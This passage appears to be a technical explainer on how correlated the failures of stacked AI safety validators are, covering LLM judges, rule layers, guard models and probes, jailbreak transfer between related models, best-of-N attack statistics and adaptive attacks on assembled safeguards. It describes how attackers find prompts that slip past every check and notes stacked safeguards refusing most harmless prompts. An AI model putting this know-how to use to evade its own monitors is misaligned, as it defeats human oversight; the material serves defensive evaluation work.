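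Yang therefore added a DeepSeek model, sending it one case per request and recording the version each time. On the 431 harmful actions DeepSeek judged, its pairs with the other four judges had an n_mult of 1.26 to 1.34 and a phi of 0.40 to 0.50. The highest phi was with GPT-5.5, so two judges from different companies, with verdicts collected separately, were as correlated as many pairs from one company. The phi between DeepSeek and the rules was only 0.06. Yang concluded that the judges with well-documented verdicts gave no evidence that changing vendor helps.

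### How far the result for rules extends

The near-zero phi for the rules comes from combining three sets of actions, and the result is weaker within single sets. The table uses n_mult rescaled so that 0 means the two validators' misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent. "Review" counts as a miss.

| Set of actions | Harmful actions | Missed by the rules | Rules and one judge | Two judges |
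|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sets combined | 560 | 14% | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Largest set, from Yang's project | 344 | 6% | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar types of action | 87 | 53% | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Code from another research team | 558 | 77% | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The rules' developers had tuned them on the remaining set. The rules and a judge never missed the same item in that set, so it gives only lower bounds.

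On the largest set, the phi coefficient between the rules and each judge ranged from 0.06 to 0.16 when "review" counted as a catch. Yang's combined figure is about zero because combining the sets hid these positive correlations. A developer adding rules to a language model should therefore plan for a modest positive correlation.

The rules' weakness on unfamiliar actions also cancelled much of their practical advantage. Yang made 12 comparisons on each set between the joint misses of pairs that included the rules and those of pairs of judges. The pair with the rules did significantly better in all 12 on the largest set when "review" counted as a miss, but did better in only one on the unfamiliar set.

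Improving the rules didn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang tested an extra set of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The new rules caught 15 more of the unfamiliar actions, but each of the four judges had already caught all 15. Adding the new rules to any three judges stopped no more actions than adding the old rules did. The new rules also made the rule layer look less independent, because its own miss rate fell while the number of joint misses stayed the same.

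The only test outside Yang's own project used code from another team. The rules missed 77% of the snippets and the judges missed between 60% and 73%, partly because Yang counted a warning as a miss. Pairs that included the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, although most of their dependence came from snippets that were hard for every validator. Pairs of judges were again more dependent than pairs that included the rules, so this ordering carried over to the other team's code better than the near-zero phi did.

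### Panels on other tasks

Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers and classified the relation between two sentences, a task that involves no jailbreaks or attempts to mislead the judge. Phi averaged 0.39 across pairs of judges and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. At that average, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 uncorrelated judges. The mean phi was 0.33 when the judges chose between two explanations of an event, and 0.44 when they chose the better of two chatbot responses.

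The two pairs of models from the same developer, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, had phi values of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, and the highest phi was 0.60, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between same-developer and different-developer pairs was larger for the chatbot responses, at 0.11, but two same-developer pairs are too few for a general estimate.

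Kohli also found that rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the possible answers or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the mean phi. Asking the judges to reason step by step made them more alike on this task, raising the mean phi to 0.46 and lowering the panel's accuracy from 72% to 69%.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of seven language models from different companies to judge whether the text of a product listing supported a claimed detail, such as the product's colour. Each model judged 12,726 listings under three differently worded sets of instructions, giving 21 configurations. The average correlation between the errors of two configurations was 0.53 when both used the same model and 0.34 when they used different models.

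The study calls these figures "within-family" and "cross-family", but each family contains only one model. The 0.53 therefore measures the effect of giving one model different instructions, and doesn't measure how alike two models from one company are. Panels of three judges had an average accuracy of 91.8% when they used three models with one set of instructions each, and 89.9% when they used one model with three sets of instructions.

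The labels in this study may make the judges look less correlated than they are. The program that generated each listing also labeled it, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label without human review if a majority of the panel agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the listings. If most judges made the same mistake and it matched the label, the study counted those judges as correct. An expert who audited 400 accepted labels overturned 3%, so the problem is probably small, but the errors it hides are the ones that many judges share.

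Scarinci and colleagues' full panel was equivalent to about 2.6 uncorrelated judges and had an accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for its best member. Kohli's panel had a similar effective number of judges, but it did no better than its best judge on the main dataset and was 6.5 points worse on another. Scarinci and colleagues accepted labels in a way that favours the panel, which may explain part of this contrast. The effective number alone doesn't predict whether a panel will beat its best member.

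*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared 13 open models that scored the quality of chatbot answers. The average correlation between models' scores was 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the benchmark. Competent judges should all give better answers higher scores, so these are not error correlations. *ROPOLL* also recorded whether each judge's scores were close to the reference scores. The average phi between these yes-or-no results was 0.45 to 0.53 across two benchmarks and three definitions of "close". One benchmark's reference scores came from GPT-4, so a judge that shared GPT-4's mistakes would have counted as accurate.

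The next table lists phi values that a developer can compare with a new result. It includes failure rates because phi depends on them.

| Validators | What they judged | Jailbreaks? | Failure rates | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma (HARD IN SOFT OUT) | Harmful prompts, scored by compliance | Yes | 36% and 50% | 0.42 |
| Two language models (Yang) | Agent actions | No | 10% to 19% | 0.33 to 0.60 |
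| Rules and a language model (Yang) | Agent actions | No | 10% to 19% | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Nine language models (Kohli) | Relation between two sentences | No | 28% to 36% | 0.39 on average |
| One model, different instructions (Scarinci and colleagues) | Product listings | No | 8% to 24% | 0.53 on average |
| Different models (Scarinci and colleagues) | Product listings | No | 8% to 24% | 0.34 on average |
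| Thirteen language models (Acharya and colleagues) | Quality of answers | No | About 10% to 50% | 0.45 to 0.53 on average |

A phi near 0.4 would be typical for a new pair of language models. A phi near 0 from a test with enough joint failures would be surprising, and the developer should check for artificial causes such as grading errors or prompts selected based on the validators' results. Yang also cites an earlier study of seven jailbreak safeguards around one model, in which phi ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, but in that study an attacker adapted the prompts to the safeguards.

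### Jailbreaks on 150 related models

Commercial models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the training at a time. They started with 75 small models of about a billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes. Each recipe was a particular choice of text sources and filters. Runs of the same recipe differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training text.

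Chang and colleagues then ran the same safety training twice on every starting model, changing only the order of the examples between runs, which produced 150 models. Each of these models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. An automated grader marked each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the researchers correlated the models' non-refusal rates across the prompts.

| What the two models had in common | Average correlation |
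|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Different data recipes and different runs | 0.779 |

Two models built on the same pretrained model were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks. Pretraining them separately on the same data noticeably lowered the correlation between their failures, and changing the data as well lowered it only a little more. The data recipe accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often they failed to refuse, but had little effect on which prompts succeeded.

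Two models had nearly identical weaknesses only if they shared a set of pretrained weights; sharing a random seed was not enough. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from the same seed, tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic made the training diverge. Models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for models trained from different seeds with that recipe.

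This may explain why the company name was such a poor guide in Kohli's panel. Two models from one company can come from separate training runs, and two products with different names can share a base model. For example, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared a text-only Llama 3.1 model with a Llama 3.2 model that builds on it and also handles images. On questions that both got wrong, they chose the same answer 97% of the time. A developer choosing a second validator should therefore check whether it shares a base model with the first.

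The correlations also show up in single attacks. Jailbreaks that work on one model tend to transfer to similar models. A prompt that worked at least nine times in ten on one model did so on another model from the same pretraining run 75% of the time, compared with 61% for a model from a different run on the same data and 59% for a model trained on different data.

The study provides only limited evidence about validators. It measured refusal, not detection, and all the models were much smaller than most deployed ones. Even the pairs from different data recipes had the same architecture and safety training, so 0.779 is not an estimate for two unrelated models. The 0.984 figure also does not apply to two validators that share a base model but had very different safety training, because Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the examples.

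The grader also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, but an audit with human labels lowered the estimate to 28%. Repeating the same mistakes on similar responses could raise the correlations between models. To check the main comparison, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models. With their labels, the correlation was still higher for models from the same pretraining run than for models from different runs. The difference was 0.16 before correction for noise, compared with 0.20 with the grader's labels.

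### Why 0.779 is not a phi of 0.78

A phi of 0.4 doesn't by itself show that a pair is far more diverse than Chang and colleagues' models. Their correlations compare rates over 20 responses and correct for the remaining noise, so they show how similar the two models' underlying probabilities of failure are. Phi compares single verdicts, so it also reflects the randomness in each response.

The correlation between two validators' miss rates can be much higher than the phi between their single verdicts. In the earlier example, both validators miss 80% of hard prompts and 20% of easy ones. Their miss rates are the same on every prompt, so the correlation between the rates is 1. The phi between their single verdicts is only 0.36, because one may fail on a hard prompt while the other succeeds.

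If the models respond independently once the prompt is fixed, Spearman's correction can be run in reverse:

single-run phi = correlation of rates × √(rA × rB)

Here, rA and rB are the two models' repeat-run correlations for single responses. In the 80/20 example both are 0.36, so phi is 1 × 0.36. If both were 0.5 for Chang and colleagues' models, the correlations of 0.984, 0.811 and 0.779 would become phi values of 0.49, 0.41 and 0.39. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but their results could be compatible with the phi values in the table above.

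This conversion applies only to responses sampled with the same settings. Chang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which a model often refuses a prompt on one attempt and answers it on the next. Developers usually run validators at a temperature at or near 0, where most verdicts stay the same when the validator is run again. A prompt that succeeds 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 might always succeed or always fail at 0, so the published correlations can't predict phi at 0.

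The mix of prompts also affects these correlations. Nearly all the models refused the plainest harmful requests and failed on the strongest jailbreak templates, which raises the correlation between any two models. Chang and colleagues subtracted the effects of each template and each harmful request for the 1,212 prompts where they could estimate both. The gap in correlation between pairs from the same pretraining run and pairs from different runs on the same data then grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Much of the similarity between separately trained models therefore came from prompts that were easy or hard for all of them.

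### Do better models share more errors?

Two studies from 2025 found that errors become more alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The figure was about 13 percentage points higher for a pair in which each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 points.

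On the larger collection of models, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, while sharing a company added about 7 and sharing an architecture about 8. Accuracy mattered on both sets of questions, but it wasn't always the strongest influence.

This study's measure doesn't work for two validators that only approve or flag. If both miss a jailbreak, they have given the same wrong answer, so the agreement rate is always 100%. The result is still relevant because it suggests that accurate models misread questions in similar ways. Part of the trend could also come from the questions, since the ones that strong models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key.

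Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy and also counts whether two models fail on the same questions. They also had nine language models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A validator may therefore be too lenient towards a model that resembles it.

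Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available. A result from 2026 gives less direct evidence about the trend. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number of judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Part of this drop comes from having fewer judges, since seven judges with the original mean phi would have an effective number of 2.09. The rest comes from an increase in the mean phi from 0.39 to 0.44. The result fits the trend but is weak evidence for it, because the selection removed only two models, and one of them, Llama 4 Scout, had contributed more to the panel's independence than any other judge.

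In Chang and colleagues' smaller models, the correlation on jailbreaks between separate pretraining runs on one data recipe was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at a billion. The correlation was highest for the largest models but didn't rise steadily with size, and all three sizes are far below those of leading models. It remains uncertain whether two state-of-the-art models share more jailbreak failures than two weaker ones. A developer who replaces both validators with better models should repeat the test, because each model's miss rate may fall faster than the joint miss rate.

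### Which differences have lowered the correlation

When two validators have equal miss rates, adding the second provides 1 − phi of the protection expected if they failed independently. In Scarinci and colleagues' product checks, a second validator using a different model would provide about 66% of that protection, compared with about 47% for one using the same model with different instructions.

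Changing the vendor has had much less effect than changing the model. In Kohli's panel, the average phi for models from different companies corresponds to 61% of the expected protection, compared with 56% for models from the same company. Yang found no clear gain from changing the vendor. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, separate pretraining runs made a difference, but different training data added little beyond that. A second vendor is therefore useful mainly for avoiding two validators built on the same base model, and the developer still needs to check that the base models differ.

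Choosing the most accurate model from each company doesn't reliably lower the correlation either, and may raise it. A more accurate model can still be the better second validator, because it can catch more of the first validator's misses even when its phi with that validator is higher.

The largest reduction in phi came from replacing a language model with rules, which work differently. At a phi of 0.1, typical of the rules in Yang's largest set, a second validator with the same miss rate as the first would provide 90% of the expected protection. At 0.43, the median for his pairs of judges, it would provide 57%. The advantage depends on having rules that cover the attacks, and it may be smaller for jailbreaks than for agent actions. A command that deletes a database has to contain certain words or symbols, but an attacker can phrase a harmful request in more ways than a list of patterns can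 anticipate.

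## From a fixed test to an attacker who adapts

A phi measured on 50 jailbreaks describes those jailbreaks and, at best, others of the same kind. An attacker has no reason to send a representative sample. In the June test, both models failed on 14 prompts, and an attacker who found one of them could keep using it, because at a temperature of 0 the models would usually respond the same way each time. The attacker's success depends on whether any prompt gets past both validators and how hard it is to find.

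Yang acknowledges that an attacker who knows the rule layer's patterns can write a harmful action that matches none of them. He therefore warns developers not to treat an n_mult near 2 as protection against an attack aimed at the actions that both layers miss.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose two validators each miss 5% of attempts and really do fail independently. A single attempt gets past both with probability 0.25%. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.9975 to the power 100, or 0.78, so at least one succeeds with probability 22%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the general formula, where p is the chance of success on one attempt and K is the number of attempts:

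chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator that misses 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Two such validators, independent | 0.25% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| Two such validators, phi 0.4 | 2.15% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Independence still helps, because an attacker needs about 277 attempts for an even chance of getting past the independent pair, but only 32 for the correlated one. If the developer suspends accounts after a few flagged prompts, that difference could decide whether the attack succeeds.

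The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some harmful requests are much easier to get through than others. If the average of 0.25% came entirely from a tenth of the requests, each with a 2.5% chance per attempt, 100 attempts per request would succeed on 9% of the requests instead of 22%.

Published attack success rates for single models are also lower than the formula gives. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, where the formula gives 3.0%. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 0.5% to 5.5%, where the formula gives 7.2%. VentureBeat reported a larger gap from Anthropic's February 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.6. When that model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th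 attempt, the rate was 78.6%, where the formula gives almost 100%. With safeguards, it was 57.1%.

A developer therefore can't calculate the risk over 1,000 attempts from a single-attempt success rate. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues instead made 100 attempts per request and estimated how the chance of success varied between requests. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often within 15 attempts.

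Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. None succeeded when the model answered each request once. When it answered each request 100 times, a language-model grader found at least one success for half the requests, and a check for refusal phrases found at least one for every request, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. A grader that wrongly marks a random 1% of answers as harmful would report at least one success for 63% of requests after 100 answers to each, even if the model never complied.

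Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not describe an attacker who learns from each failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, similarly notes that near-copies of one prompt, independent variations and adaptive attacks each produce a different curve.

### Three questions about one set of safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against attacks that do adapt. They placed seven safeguards around a target model, singly and together:

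- a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts and responses
- a filter that blocks wording the target model finds improbable
- a simpler check for unusual tokens (the pieces of text that models process)
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the target's internal activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
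- an aggregator that sends altered copies of the prompt to the target and goes with the majority response

The study mainly targeted Vicuna-7B and was repeated on Llama-2-7b-chat, both older open-weight models. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, an automated search kept revising the prompt to get past the safeguard. Each search ran three times. The safeguard counted as failing if the target still gave a harmful answer.

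They separate three questions that are easy to confuse.

| Question | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Do the same behaviours get past each safeguard when each is attacked separately? | The behaviour, but not the prompt |
| Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt? | The exact prompt |
| What gets past the assembled system? | Nothing, because the attacker targets the whole system |

A shared jailbreak test like the June experiment shows whether both validators fail on the same prompt. In an earlier version of their paper, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards separately but described them as failing on the same inputs. The phi range of 0.30 to 0.75 that Yang quotes comes from that earlier version.

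The answer to one question doesn't determine the others. Suppose an attacker gets all 100 behaviours past the wording filter with fluent prompts that the guard model would catch, and all 100 past the guard model with strange prompts that the filter would catch. Every behaviour gets past each safeguard when the two are attacked separately, but no prompt in the collection gets past both. These results don't show whether the assembled pair would stop nothing, because the attacker can find prompts that satisfy both checks at once, or everything, because no such prompts exist.

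### Separate attacks and the guard model's low phi

Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours. Only two of the seven safeguards clearly lowered that rate on Vicuna. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test, in which every safeguard received the same 800 prompts.

| Safeguard | Success of the attack aimed at it | Shared prompts blocked (of 800) | Phi with the undefended model |
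|---|---|---|---|
| Wording filter | 72% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Early probe | 75% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Unusual-token check | 74% | 7 | 0.98 |
| Middle probe | 73% | 30 | 0.94 |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 0 | 0.65 |
| Aggregator | 65% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 3% | 786 | 0.07 |

In the separate attacks, phi was 0.49 to 0.65 for the fifteen pairs without the guard model, about as high as for two runs of the attack with no safeguard.

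The six pairs with the guard model had a phi of only 0.01 to 0.11 because the guard rarely failed, so these low values aren't evidence that it failed independently of the others. The guard failed on about 3 behaviours in 100, and the wording filter failed on 72. At those rates, phi can't exceed about 0.11, which is the value this pair had, so the guard's few failures were on behaviours that also got past the filter. The guard was a valuable safeguard because it blocked nearly everything.

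### Testing the same prompts with no safeguard

The 800 shared prompts were the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this part of the study only once, so they could not measure how much its results vary between runs.

The wording filter and the early probe had a phi of 1.0 with each other because neither blocked a single prompt, so Vicuna gave the same answers behind either one as it would have with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this by also scoring the undefended model on the same prompts. This no-defence control had a phi of 1.0 with both safeguards. Without it, the match between the two safeguards would have looked like a perfect shared weakness.

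The control explained most of the other correlations too. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one safeguard changed how the model generated its answer. Each of these pairs had a phi within 0.04 of the smaller of the two safeguards' phi values with the undefended model. The phi between two safeguards therefore mostly reflected how little one of them did.

This pattern depends on counting harmful answers. If the developer had instead counted each safeguard's verdicts, phi would have been undefined for two safeguards that approved all 800 prompts, because neither one's verdicts would vary. A developer who scores the final answer needs the control to avoid crediting the safeguard with the target model's own refusals.

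A high block rate can mislead in the same way. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but its phi with the undefended model was 0.965. Almost everything it blocked would have failed anyway. The unusual-token check blocked only 295, but these included many prompts that would have worked, and its phi was 0.52.

Judges can have this problem too. Karne's monitors, for example, mostly caught requests that Gemma already refused. Suppose a judge flags 64 of 100 jailbreaks and the chatbot behind it would have refused all 64. The judge's detection rate on the test is 64%, but it prevents no harmful answers.

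The control also helps avoid the opposite mistake of blaming a safeguard for the effect of a better attack. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on 15% of behaviours with no safeguard and on 50% when it targeted the aggregator. Most of this increase came from stronger prompts, which the attack found by searching for ones that still worked after small alterations. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the prompts developed against the aggregator to the undefended model, 42% worked there as well.

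### Attacking the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed next attacked several combinations of safeguards as complete systems, in which any safeguard could stop the prompt. They compared the results with an estimate based on the separate attacks, which was the share of behaviours that had got past every safeguard in the combination individually. The table also gives the rate predicted by multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates.

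| System on Vicuna | Rates multiplied | Separate results combined | Assembled system | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, no guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Wording filter and unusual-token check | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Unusual-token check and aggregator | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |

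None of the four assembled pairs let through less than its stronger member alone. The six-safeguard system let through only 7 percentage points less than its best member. With the guard model added, the full system let through 2%, compared with 3% for the guard alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On Llama-2, the six-safeguard system let through 6%, compared with the 1% predicted from the safeguards' separate results.

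The estimate from combining the separate results allows for correlation between the safeguards, yet it underestimated the leak from all five systems in the table. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to safeguards interacting once assembled. Chance in the attack is a simpler explanation for the pairs. The combined estimate counts a behaviour only if separate searches against both members succeed, whereas an attacker facing the assembled pair needs only one search to succeed. Requiring two successes lowers the rate even without safeguards. One run against undefended Vicuna succeeds on 74% of behaviours, but at the repeat-run correlation of 0.62, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. That 7-point gap is close to the gaps of 7 to 9 points for the four pairs.

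Interaction between the safeguards better explains the refusals of harmless requests, which involved no search. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone on 100 harmless prompts, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard alone had caused the model to refuse. The refusal prompt and the aggregator change what the target model generates, so their effects can build on each other. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the assembled system answered only two.

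Even a test of the assembled system holds only for the attack used. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate attacks with a second method, in which a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. This method tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first and did worse against six of the seven safeguards, but it did better against the guard model, succeeding on 19% of behaviours instead of 3%. The guard recognised the first attack's recombined stock sentences as a jailbreak, whereas the second attack reworded the request itself until it looked harmless. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have overestimated the guard model, which provided most of the protection.

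### From these safeguards to two chat-model judges

This study's results are weak evidence about how a pair of chat models would perform as judges. Only one of the seven safeguards, the guard model, was a language model that judged text, so no pair contained two such judges. The four assembled pairs consisted mostly of safeguards that blocked almost nothing under attack, so it isn't surprising that adding one of these to another gave no benefit. Two judges that each catch most jailbreaks could do better. Both target models were small and old, and the attacks used only single prompts, not longer conversations.

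If both judges receive the original prompt and neither sees the other's verdict, their order makes no difference, and some of the interactions may not occur either.

The distinction between the three questions does carry over, because it follows from what each test holds fixed. The problem of an attacker searching for joint failures carries over too. Yang's judges had correlated misses on actions that nobody had adapted to fool them, so his study can't show how much higher the joint miss rate would be if an attacker revised each action after seeing it blocked. The guard model is the closest thing to a judge in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, and its failure rate rose sixfold when the attack changed, which gives some reason for caution.

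### Testing the pair as an attacker would

The shared test still helps a developer choose between candidate pairs with little effort. Yang recommends measuring the assembled system afterwards, as do Alotaibi and Ahmed. For two judges in front of a chatbot, the developer can begin by sending every test prompt to the chatbot with the judges turned off. The judges can make a difference only on the prompts it answers harmfully, so the developer should report the joint failure rate on those prompts as well as on the full set.

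The developer then attacks the chatbot and both judges together, using at least two different methods. To see what the second judge adds, the developer repeats the attacks under the same conditions on the chatbot and the better judge alone. *EvalSafetyGap* advises choosing the number of attempts beforehand and reporting success at several points, such as after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so that nobody can pick a flattering stopping point. The developer should also run harmless prompts through the whole system, because testing Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards separately badly underestimated the combined system's refusals.

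These results no longer apply when the system changes, because a new model version, an edited instruction to a judge or a different cut-off creates a different pair of validators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists significant changes to a deployed system and newly discovered ways around safeguards among the reasons to test again.

A provider can also change the model without notice, as happened with Yang's Opus judge. Yang's new verdicts from a DeepSeek judge had about the same miss rate as an older set, 8%, but the false alarm rate had fallen from 8.5% to 3.3%. Differences in the instructions may have contributed to the drop. A repeat test using only harmful prompts would not have detected the drop.

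Replaying the prompts that succeeded last time is a quick first check after an update. If they now fail, the developer knows only that those prompts no longer work. An attacker would search for new ones, so the developer needs to run a new search against the updated pair.
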